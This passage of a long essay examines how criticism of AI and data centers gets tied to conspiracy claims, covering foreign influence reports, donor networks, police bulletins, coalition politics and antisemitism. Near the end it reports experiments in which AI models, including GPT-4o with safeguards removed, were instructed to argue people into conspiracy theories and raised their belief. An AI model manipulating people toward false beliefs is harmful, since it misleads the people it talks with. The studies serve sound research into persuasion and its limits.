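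O'Leary's accusation was about what the groups had supposedly done, and tax records could provide evidence against it. By the three questions, he made an unsupported accusation rather than blaming people for who they were. The accusation seems to have done little to help Stratos. The president of the state senate, a leading supporter of the project, lost his primary in June, as did two of the commissioners who had voted for it. O'Leary also halved the project's area.

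### The claim in Washington

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum made a broader claim in May, telling an audience that the opposition was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money". On June 4, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and two colleagues wrote to the FBI director and two White House advisers requesting a briefing. *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* (Portuondo, 2026) quotes committee Republicans as claiming "strong evidence" of campaigns linked to China.

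Much of that evidence came from advocacy groups. According to Gizmodo, the letter relied partly on the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that promotes cryptocurrency. It also cited Power The Future, which accuses national environmental organizations and "billionaire-backed donor networks" of pretending that their campaigns are local. That accusation does not involve China. If a national organization conceals its role in helping a town fight a data center, that is worth exposing, but the townspeople may still have asked for its help.

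President Trump changed his position over the summer. Asked on June 4 whether China was funding the movement, he answered, "No, I'm not worried about it," according to Prokerala's *Trump dismisses concerns on China backing opposition to data centre projects*. By August he was saying that China "could not be happier" with it, and in September he called efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy", as ABC News reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). The September claim would be very hard to test because Trump applied it to any effort to limit AI, without allowing that some opponents might be honest.

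### What foreign accounts did

In June OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that had been used to try to influence the US debate about AI. It thought a private Chinese company working for provincial governments ran them. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes how the operators posed as Americans and asked ChatGPT for short comments and comic strips blaming data centers for rising electricity bills. They posted these on X beside links to real news stories. OpenAI found no evidence that the material spread much beyond the operators' own accounts.

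A second group of banned accounts mostly attacked American tariffs and technology policy. Its operators also produced Chinese-language comments on other subjects, including the claim that "Jewish capital manipulates public opinion". The same propaganda operation therefore produced both economic antisemitism and content about AI, though OpenAI does not report that the operators connected the two.

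In August, X said it had found 200,000 accounts in a suspected Chinese network. About 200 of them had posted about AI and energy.

Alethea, a company that sells analysis of online threats to businesses, covered more countries in *All Politics Are Local, Until There's a Foreign Megaphone* (2026), which counted about 700 mentions of data centers in Chinese, Russian and Iranian state media from January to June, or roughly four a day. It also describes Facebook pages with names such as "Life in Oklahoma" that people in Bangladesh filled with AI-generated pictures. The Russian operation it discusses fabricated stories, including a predicted earthquake, but those were about a data center in Armenia. Alethea wrote that foreign states "did not create this grievance".

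Richards reviewed Alethea's examples and found that most of the foreign posts repeated American journalism. Pro-Russian accounts reposted heat-camera footage from the public broadcaster PBS, and Chinese outlets rewrote reports by Reuters and *The New York Times*. A state can spread a true story for bad reasons, and readers deserve to know who is doing it, but a Chinese newspaper printing the story about electricity bills doesn't make it false.

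The best evidence of foreign-linked money concerns a few activist groups. In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, Masley (2026) accepts that a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party funds fringe American organizations, and that these groups helped many angry residents block a data center in one or two places. He considers their contribution tiny compared with the local backlash. Masley is not defending his own side, since he is not opposed to industry and says he has become more favorable to markets since college.

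### From repeating a complaint to causing it

The evidence shows that foreign accounts repeated American complaints. Showing that these accounts caused the opposition would require evidence that many Americans saw the posts, that the posts changed their minds, and that those people would otherwise have accepted the data centers. Alethea told Richards, "The analysis does not attempt to measure impact." But it warned of "material disruption" to projects, which a reader could easily mistake for a finding.

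People summarizing the evidence made larger claims. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) was about the 200 X accounts, and it describes the opposition as "very real". The industry lobby TechNet welcomed the House letter and wrote that foreign actors were "behind coordinated efforts to generate public opposition", but OpenAI soon reported that the operators it caught had joined an existing debate. In July the Office of Rep. Gooden (2026) cited OpenAI's report in a letter asking the Justice Department to investigate foreign influence. Asking for an inquiry into a failed operation is reasonable, but the request doesn't show that the operation worked.

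The polls are also hard to attribute to foreign influence. *Will reports of foreign influence campaigns be used to discredit valid criticisms of artificial intelligence?* (Roth, 2026) cites Gallup's March finding that 75% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans would oppose an AI data center where they lived. More people objected to a data center than to a nuclear power plant. Residents in Virginia told reporters about noise, fumes and gas turbines next door (*Trump says China is driving anger at US data centres*, The Star, 2026). *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* reports that Graphika, a company that analyzes social media, had followed the opposition for a year without seeing organized or large-scale foreign influence.

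None of this proves the effect was zero. Opposition in one national survey rose by 12 percentage points between early spring and August, and a small part of that could have come from posts whose origin nobody has traced. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) found that one of the Bangladeshi pages, "Indiana Life," had 44,000 followers. Researchers could test for an effect by comparing how fast opposition grew in states that had such pages and in similar states that did not, much as Wang compared counties with good and bad radio reception of Father Coughlin's broadcasts. The comparison would work only if the pages' owners had not picked states where people were already angry.

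In November the Chinese funding story merged with an older one about George Soros, the Jewish financier and donor to liberal causes. Antisemites have for years claimed that he secretly directs migration, protests and revolutions, and they once made similar claims about the Rothschilds. That month a union electrician in Washington State filed a class action accusing a Soros foundation of running a Chinese-backed scheme against data centers in Seattle. *Soros Groups Orchestrated China-Funded Scheme To Harass Seattle Data Center Developers* (Catenacci, 2026) reports his allegation that the scheme cost him hundreds of thousands of dollars in wages.

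That history does not make the suit antisemitic. The electrician alleges specific acts, which bank records and testimony could refute. If he won, the foundation would owe damages, as any other foundation would for the same conduct. But many readers will see only the headline, and some of them already believe that a Jewish billionaire arranges popular movements. The same week, voters across the country approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centers, a result that a conspiracy could produce only if a great many people took part.

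### Effective altruism and its money

The accusation that a few billionaires direct the AI safety movement is better supported. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the ways to do the most good, and many of its members came to see advanced AI as one of the gravest dangers to humanity. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, calculated in December 2023 that effective altruists had put about half a billion dollars into organizations concerned with AI's threat to human survival. David Sacks, a technology investor who was the White House's AI adviser until early 2026, has blamed effective altruist billionaires for the campaign to regulate AI.

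AI's critics do receive large sums, and the money comes from few people. The largest source is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which distributes much of the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Stephen McAleese estimated in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023) that it had spent about $336 million on AI safety, or about 12% of its total giving. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has given tens of millions more. In 2021, the programmer Vitalik Buterin gave cryptocurrency worth about $665 million to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superhuman AI.

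Some of these donors also had a stake in the industry. Tallinn led the first large investment in Anthropic, and Moskovitz took part in it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding Horizon, an organization that paid for AI fellows in congressional offices. Horizon answered that it did not place fellows to pursue particular policies. Voters could reasonably want to know who pays the people advising their representatives, whatever those people believe.

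In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He meant that the company was frightening the public to win rules that would burden smaller rivals. Dario Amodei replied that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that the California law it had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. This is a good answer about startups, but a less complete one about competitors large enough to fall under the law but poorer than Anthropic. Someone could study whether compliance costs those companies proportionally more.

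Weiss-Blatt found most of her figures in published grant records, so most of this network is not hidden. Its members also disagree in public. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked every laboratory to stop training more powerful systems for six months, and Anthropic continued training them. People who want lighter regulation have rich backers too. In August 2025 a group of investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments. Research grants and election money serve different purposes, but a disclosure law could cover both.

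Like the story about China, the stronger version of the claim goes from saying that funders paid for a message to saying that they created the belief behind it. Open Philanthropy helped fund the Center for AI Safety, which in May 2023 published a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The grants helped make the statement possible, but they do not explain why Geoffrey Hinton signed it, since he had left his job at Google that spring to speak freely about the danger.

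Weiss-Blatt's criticism is structural when it concerns named grants and conflicts of interest. Donors' records could correct it, and disclosure would be a suitable remedy. The claim comes closer to a cabal myth when people call anyone worried about AI an "effective altruist". Accepting the label then seems to confirm the claim, and so does rejecting it, because a denial looks like concealment. Even a resident of Box Elder County who has never heard of Moskovitz is treated as serving his interests.

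### TESCREAL and Thiel's Antichrist

Some of the same donors appear in an account from the opposite political direction. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on language models, coined the acronym TESCREAL with the philosopher Émile Torres. It stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These related movements mostly hope technology will transform humanity or carry it into space.

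Gebru and Torres argue in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) that a group of ideas that includes transhumanism explains why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do almost anything a person can. They say these ideas share members, donors and origins, and trace them to twentieth-century eugenics. Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism", was also president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres also argue that the promise of a future utopia lets companies excuse the harm they do to people now, and that talk of "safety" helps them escape accountability. They want engineers to build systems for specific tasks, because people can define and test such systems.

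James Hughes and Eli Sennesh objected to an earlier version in *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL* (2023). They argued that the acronym TESCREAL works like a conspiracy theory because it uses acquaintances and shared donors to link people with conflicting aims into one sinister movement. It also leaves out socialists and feminists who hoped technology would free people from drudgery and disease. Hughes once ran the World Transhumanist Association, which gave him a stake in the dispute but also direct knowledge that transhumanists included people on the left.

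The charge of conspiracy thinking seems too strong. Gebru and Torres quote what people published under their own names and do not allege a secret plan. They criticize beliefs, which people can give up, and their remedy would change how companies build AI without removing anyone for belonging to a group. But Hughes and Sennesh identified a real weakness, which is that the bundle includes both people who want to stop advanced AI and people who want to build it as fast as possible. Torres answers that both camps dream of a future beyond ordinary humanity but disagree about how to reach it. Even so, knowing that someone belongs to the bundle doesn't tell you what they will do about AI. The profit motive might explain the race to build it just as well. One could test this by asking whether companies run by people with no interest in these philosophies invest any less in AI.

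Peter Thiel, a billionaire investor and co-founder of the surveillance and data company Palantir, gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in autumn 2025. In leaked recordings he suggested that the modern Antichrist would be "a luddite who wants to stop all science", and named the climate activist Greta Thunberg and the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky as examples of the type. He feared that someone would use the threat of catastrophe to justify a world government.

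This claim includes a sensible concern about power concentration, because an international body strong enough to stop AI everywhere would itself need checks. A critic could propose limits on its powers and a way to dismiss its leaders. Calling Yudkowsky a type of the Antichrist adds nothing to that argument. No evidence could disprove the label, and people who believe it are unlikely to negotiate with him over the wording of a treaty.

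### Police monitoring of AI's critics

Police have treated some criticism of AI as a possible sign of terrorism. Police in Philadelphia applied the category "domestic violent extremists", which the FBI also uses. Researchers use a narrower term, "anti-technology extremism", for ideologies that justify violence to destroy technology. The term appears in the subtitle of Lubrano's 2025 book *Stop the Machines*.

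For *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI*, Sledge and Biddle (2026) obtained a December 2025 bulletin by the Delaware Valley Intelligence Center, a fusion center inside the Philadelphia Police Department. Fusion centers were set up after the September 11, 2001 attacks to share intelligence between agencies. The center's analysts wrote that extremists, from white supremacists to anarchists, were "likely interested" in attacking data centers, and sent the warning to local, state and federal police agencies across the country.

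The analysts admitted that they had no specific information about plans to attack data centers around Philadelphia. They relied on news reports and social media posts, including an anonymous wish to "burn down" data centers, a Facebook meme and references to the war against thinking machines in the novel *Dune*. They also listed "disruptive First Amendment activity" as an indicator of risk. The First Amendment protects speech, assembly and petition, so the phrase could cover a noisy but lawful protest.

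Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in Philadelphia, was troubled that the center had associated AI skeptics with terrorists. Pennsylvania had made a similar mistake. In 2010 its governor apologized after the state's homeland security office paid a private firm for reports on groups that included opponents of gas drilling.

The shooting at the Indianapolis councilman's home four months later showed that the analysts were right to expect violence. But if police count protest as a warning sign, they will have thousands of harmless people to watch and less time for the few who are buying weapons. People may also stop posting, or stay away from county meetings where officials could have heard them, if they learn that a post may put them in a police bulletin. The bulletin's standard is also weak on the first of the three questions, because it makes protesters suspects for sharing a cause with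 people who might commit a crime. Under a narrower standard, police would look for threats against particular people or places, attempts to get weapons, and scouting of a site.

### Using a warning to silence critics

A warning about scapegoating or foreign propaganda can be accurate and still silence fair criticism. The Emergency Committee for Israel's video about Occupy was one such warning. With AI, someone might find a Chinese account or an antisemitic post among thousands of complaints about electricity bills, present it as typical, and call on the protesters to disown it. The protesters would then spend the meeting denying that they are agents or bigots, and the utility would never have to explain the bills. The historians' dispute about Hofstadter and the Populists was a scholarly version of this conflict.

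Jim Prosser, a communications consultant and former Twitter executive, told Axios that the technology industry wanted to use the "Chinese psyop" story to change the conversation about data centers. He pointed out that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, had come to agree about data centers, which Chinese propaganda was unlikely to explain.

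AI companies could also use antisemitism to deflect criticism. Sam Altman is Jewish, and some people who hate him for that will also repeat ordinary criticisms of OpenAI. An OpenAI spokesman who responded to a question about the company's power by talking about those people would be using a real danger to avoid a fair question. A critic could still ask whether OpenAI should have to let outsiders inspect its models. Critics who dismiss every report of antisemitism as a corporate trick would leave Jewish members of their own movement to deal with it alone.

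The three questions can be misused too, particularly the one about evidence. Companies and counties often keep the terms of a data center's power and water supply confidential, so residents have to guess. A developer can call the guesses a conspiracy theory because residents can't prove them. The money trust committee also had difficulty getting evidence from the large New York banks. A resident who says "we think we are paying for that power line, so show us the contract" is making a claim that evidence could refute, even if only the developer has it.

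## What AI's critics do to keep out scapegoating

Groups that campaign against AI have written more rules about violence than about scapegoating, probably because violence is the problem they have had to face. In November 2025, Stop AI, a small protest group, announced that one of its founders was missing and might be dangerous, and alerted security staff at the major AI companies. Five months later, someone firebombed Sam Altman's home.

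Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, called the attack "utterly indefensible" that same day in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). The suspect had a slight connection with PauseAI, which campaigns for an international pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. He had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. PauseAI said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that none of the messages explicitly called for violence, that moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message, and that it banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as is usual after a ban, but stopped once the group realized that investigators might need them.

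PauseAI and Stop AI both denied that he had ever been a member, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). He had asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The group told him it would, and he stopped posting there, KRDO reports.

Moderators at both groups were paying attention, but a ban only removes a person from a forum. PauseAI argues that without organized, peaceful movements, desperate people would act alone with nobody urging restraint. That is plausible but hard to prove, because nobody can count the people a peaceful group has calmed down, and the suspect had access to such a group for two years.

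### What the codes of conduct cover

PauseAI's *Code of Conduct* prohibits statements that demean or stereotype people because of their race, religion or similar characteristics, even as jokes. Penalties range from an informal reminder to a permanent ban. Members can report violations to a safeguarding officer, but the code still lists the outside contact for complaints about senior leaders as "to be confirmed". Demonstrators also pledge under PauseAI's *Protesters Code of Conduct* to stay nonviolent, avoid derogatory remarks and report anyone who breaks the rules.

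PauseAI is a federation whose local groups have a good deal of autonomy. Under a charter that PauseAI (2026) adopted in March, a new local group needs approval before it can use the organization's resources or appear on its website. That gives the leaders a little of the power Ernest Manning used to purge Alberta's Social Credit party, and more power than anyone had at Occupy.

The code would clearly apply to a member who blamed Jews for AI. It would be harder to use against someone who said that "the people who always ran the banks" were behind OpenAI, since the remark mentions no religion. The code does not discuss conspiracy theories or limit which outside groups a chapter may march with. Taken literally, its instruction to "critique ideas, not people" would, like Attac's rule about persons, forbid accusing an executive of lying. The charter is better on this point because it objects to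 decisions made by "a handful of developers behind closed doors", and making those decisions openly would resolve the complaint whoever the developers were.

### Sharing a stage with Steve Bannon

In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute gathered about 90 people at a hotel in New Orleans to agree on principles for AI. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that the guests included church leaders, trade unionists, progressive organizers and Trump supporters, and that none of them knew who else was coming. The institute invited nobody from the AI industry because its staff had seen company representatives dominate such meetings. At least 94% of those present approved each principle.

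The result was the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Steve Bannon. According to Hardin (2026), *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition*, its 33 principles include labels that tell people when they are dealing with a bot and criminal liability for executives responsible for certain serious harms. The criticism is structural, and the rules would bind any company. But none of the declaration's five themes covers how its supporters talk about people, so someone could accept every principle and still blame AI on an ethnic group.

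Steve Bannon has come close to scapegoating. In January 2025 he told an Italian newspaper that Elon Musk should go back to South Africa, and asked why white South Africans had any say in American affairs. Bannon could have criticized Musk's political spending and government contracts without mentioning where Musk was born.

In September Bernie Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other at the institute's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Both attacked the power of the technology industry, but they disagreed about China, according to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026). Sanders wanted a treaty with Beijing to pause advanced AI, and Bannon wanted to cut the Chinese Communist Party off from American chips and technology.

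The main argument for such alliances is that larger numbers put more pressure on lawmakers. Randi Weingarten, the teachers' union president, told Nguyen that her union could do only so much by itself, but that lawmakers would be nervous if it joined other unions, religious organizations and some of its usual opponents. Others in New Orleans said they would not have the luxury of debating their other disagreements if AI went badly. People of both parties have opposed data centers together, and between January and March 2026 their opposition delayed or stopped at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in total, according to Spotlight PA (2026). A broad coalition might also include speakers whom conservative voters already trust, who could explain those voters' troubles without a scapegoat. John Ryan tried something similar with Father Coughlin's Catholic listeners, though with little success.

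Some critics on the left object to appearing alongside the far right. World Socialist Web Site's *The "Pro-Human Assembly" on AI* (2026) accuses Sanders and the union leaders of making the far right respectable. It complains that Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder and the event's host, introduced Sanders and Bannon in nearly identical language. The site is fiercely partisan and calls Bannon a fascist, but the concern about respectability does not depend on that label. Drumont's readers believed what he said about Jews partly because he had been right about the Panama bribes, and an audience that hears Bannon make a fair point about AI companies may trust him more on immigration.

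Spitfire News raises the more practical objection that left-wing members of these coalitions rarely get to decide how officials enforce the laws they help pass. Its example is a Florida bill to stop children from opening accounts with companion chatbots without a parent's permission. Enforcing it would probably mean checking everyone's age, and adults might have to upload identity documents. Humans First, a group with organizers from both left and right, supported the bill. At its New York town hall, nearly everyone raised a hand when asked whether mass surveillance worried them.

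It is unclear whether sharing a stage with Bannon has achieved much. A town can block a data center without national figures if neighbors from both parties turn up. When The Jerusalem Post (2026) described the alliance, Sanders's bill to halt data center construction had no co-sponsors in the Senate, and the House version had only Democratic ones. According to Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming*, Humans First has separated its left and right wings because organizers concluded that the two sides spoke different political languages. Each wing can now speak to its own audience but will hear less of what the other tells people.

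In 2022 Tegmark signed a Future of Life Institute letter offering $100,000 to a foundation connected with *Nya Dagbladet*, a Swedish outlet that Expo, an anti-racist magazine, describes as pro-Nazi. The institute gave its account in *Statement on a controversial rejected grant proposal* (2023). According to Tegmark, later checks showed that the foundation did not share the institute's values, and in November 2022 the institute told it that there would be no grant. The checks stopped the grant before any money was paid but after the institute had offered it in writing, and Tegmark promised to improve them.

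### Naming a company or naming a class

Coalitions also have to choose what to call their opponents. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers pointed to Anthropic's decision that February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. "Not safe" is a sweeping verdict that Anthropic can dispute, but the February decision is on record and the company could reverse it.

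Eight state attorneys general were more specific when they sued OpenAI that October, alleging that the company had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Like the money trust committee, they made a charge that documents and witnesses could refute, because a court can compare what OpenAI told the public with what its staff knew.

Other critics name a class of people. Bannon told the assembly that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs". The AI Now Institute published a coalition statement objecting to a federal AI plan "written by and for tech billionaires". Some writers prefer "tech bros", and the journalist Gil Duran calls his newsletter about Silicon Valley's antidemocratic thinkers *The Nerd Reich*.

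People who talk this way have a good argument for doing so, since attacking one company at a time can help its rivals. Schneier on Security's *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* describes two camps spending on American elections, one backed by people affiliated with OpenAI and the other by Anthropic, each with a definition of "safety" that suits it. A campaigner who adopts either definition ends up helping one of the companies. The essay advises organizers to reject both and campaign against the concentration of corporate wealth and power. Voters also need to know who opposes them, and few will remember a list of subsidiaries. Brandeis called the opening chapter of *Other People's Money* "Our Financial Oligarchy" and then described exactly which positions the bankers combined.

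"Oligarch" is defensible for the same reason. It describes someone who turns great wealth into political power, and a limit on campaign spending could reduce that power. "Tech bro" is worse because it describes a type of man. It includes thousands of young programmers who make none of the important decisions, and it leaves out Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic. Someone who knows only Duran's title would think the enemy is nerds who resemble Nazis, although he writes about particular investors and their ideas.

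Even "oligarch" can become vague if nobody says what the oligarchs did. Amy Kremer, who leads the conservative side of Humans First, said of the AI industry, "All they care about is power and control and money." No document could disprove her claim, and listeners can decide for themselves who "they" are.

No experiment seems to have compared the effects of these words. Researchers could show people versions of the same complaint about AI that refer to "oligarchs", "tech bros" or five companies by name, then ask how much they blame various groups, including Jews.

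### Written advice for organizers

Organizers have had written advice on this subject since at least 1990, when Chip Berlet, a researcher on the American far right, published *Right Woos Left*. Berlet described how far-right groups, including followers of the conspiracy theorist Lyndon LaRouche, courted left-wing activists with material about the CIA and the approaching Gulf War. Activists passed it on because it attacked people they already opposed. Berlet urged activists to find out where the material came from, and to refuse alliances with these groups even when they agreed about the war. An organizer who took this advice would probably have declined to appear with Bannon, although Bannon, a nationalist broadcaster with millions of followers, is a different case from a fringe sect.

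Berlet's *Toxic to Democracy* (2009) treats conspiracy theories as scapegoating in the form of a story. The story divides the world into good and evil and persuades people they must act before it is too late. Berlet accepts that real conspiracies exist and wants critics to investigate them with evidence while focusing on institutions.

April Rosenblum's pamphlet for left-wing activists, *The Past Didn't Go Anywhere* (2007), mainly argues that antisemitism often does not look like other kinds of oppression. It can leave many Jews prosperous and visible while leading everyone else to see them as the people in charge, so activists who recognize injustice by looking for poverty may miss it. Antisemitism also protects whoever actually has power, by giving the public someone else to be angry with. Rosenblum wanted movements to make opposing it part of their ordinary work rather than leave it to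 their Jewish members.

Nobody seems to have tested whether groups that use these guides have fewer problems. The case for them rests on historical evidence, some of it strong. The Frankfurt members of Attac who worked with a right-wing group against the subway sale made the mistake Berlet had warned about, and the *Nya Dagbladet* letter shows why checks should come before promises. Rosenblum's account fits the German towns where a Jewish banker's failure helped the Nazis and a similar bank's failure did not. But this history is better evidence that the guides identify the problem correctly than that they prevent it. A federation like PauseAI could test them by training half its chapters, chosen at random, then sending all of them a leaflet that hints at a cabal and counting how many in each half notice.

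### Arguing with people who believe in a plot

Researchers have tested factual correction much more thoroughly, mostly by having an AI do the correcting. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, ran two experiments with 2,193 American adults who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and their reasons for believing it, then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. They then had a conversation with an AI that argued against the theory, and rated their confidence again.

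In the first experiment, average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6. The researchers then changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them made no clear difference, and neither did presenting the exchange as a debate or halving the length of the answers. But when they instructed the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, belief fell by only 3.8 points. The experiment could detect only large differences between versions, so some of the other changes may have had small effects.

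The second experiment added a comparison group that talked with an AI about something else, such as cats and dogs. Belief fell by 14.6 points among people who discussed their theory and by 1.4 points in the comparison group. A single written message that answered a person's own reasons lowered belief by 11.8 points. After the full conversation, 23% of those who had leaned toward believing their theory leaned against it. Most still believed it, but with less confidence.

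These results suggest that a well-informed person could do much the same, though knowing enough would be hard because believers give such different reasons. That variety may also help explain why Baobao Zhang's participants did not change their views after reading about automation, since everyone in a group read the same information regardless of their own reasons.

The same method can also spread false beliefs. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned an AI to argue for or against it.

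| AI model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite being instructed to argue for it, so belief in it fell by 14 points. The ordinary safeguards on GPT-4o made almost no difference, while an instruction to be accurate removed about two thirds of the harm. Some harm remained because a model can mislead people with selectively chosen true statements.

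The AI then corrected its false claims in a second conversation with the participants it had misled. In the first experiment, this left them believing the theory less than they had at the start. Outside a laboratory, though, people rarely get a correction minutes after being misled. When the AI argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in favor of it fell by about 24 percentage points, a much larger change than the increases it produced by arguing for the theory.

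The main measure in both papers was belief in whatever theory a participant had named, so neither tested group blame. A person can stop believing that the moon landing was fake without changing their mind about any ethnic group.

An earlier experiment did look at attitudes to a group. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, studied 1,224 American adults who believed at least one of six such theories. Some discussed their belief with an AI that argued against it, some discussed working from home, and some only read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. Belief fell by 13.1 points more among those who discussed their belief than among those who discussed working from home, and by 9.3 points more than among those who only read the warning. Labelling the belief without giving evidence therefore reduced it much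 less than arguing against it.

The effect on feelings about Jews was smaller. Participants rated how favorably they saw Jews, also from 0 to 100, and on average the conversation made no clear difference. Among the 266 who had started below 50, favorability rose by about 7 points more than in the group that discussed working from home. After a month, the researchers could still detect roughly half of the initial changes using their preferred method. A simpler comparison of the groups still showed lower belief in the theories but no longer showed a clear improvement in attitudes toward Jews.

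The Anti-Defamation League supported the study, according to its *Experimental AI Chatbots Significantly Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (2025). The method worked less well on the most antisemitic participants, and none of the six theories was about AI. The far-right users who think Jews censor chatbots would be especially hard to persuade, because they could take a chatbot's corrections as further proof of the censorship. They would also have to agree to the conversation, whereas the participants in these experiments had signed up for a study.
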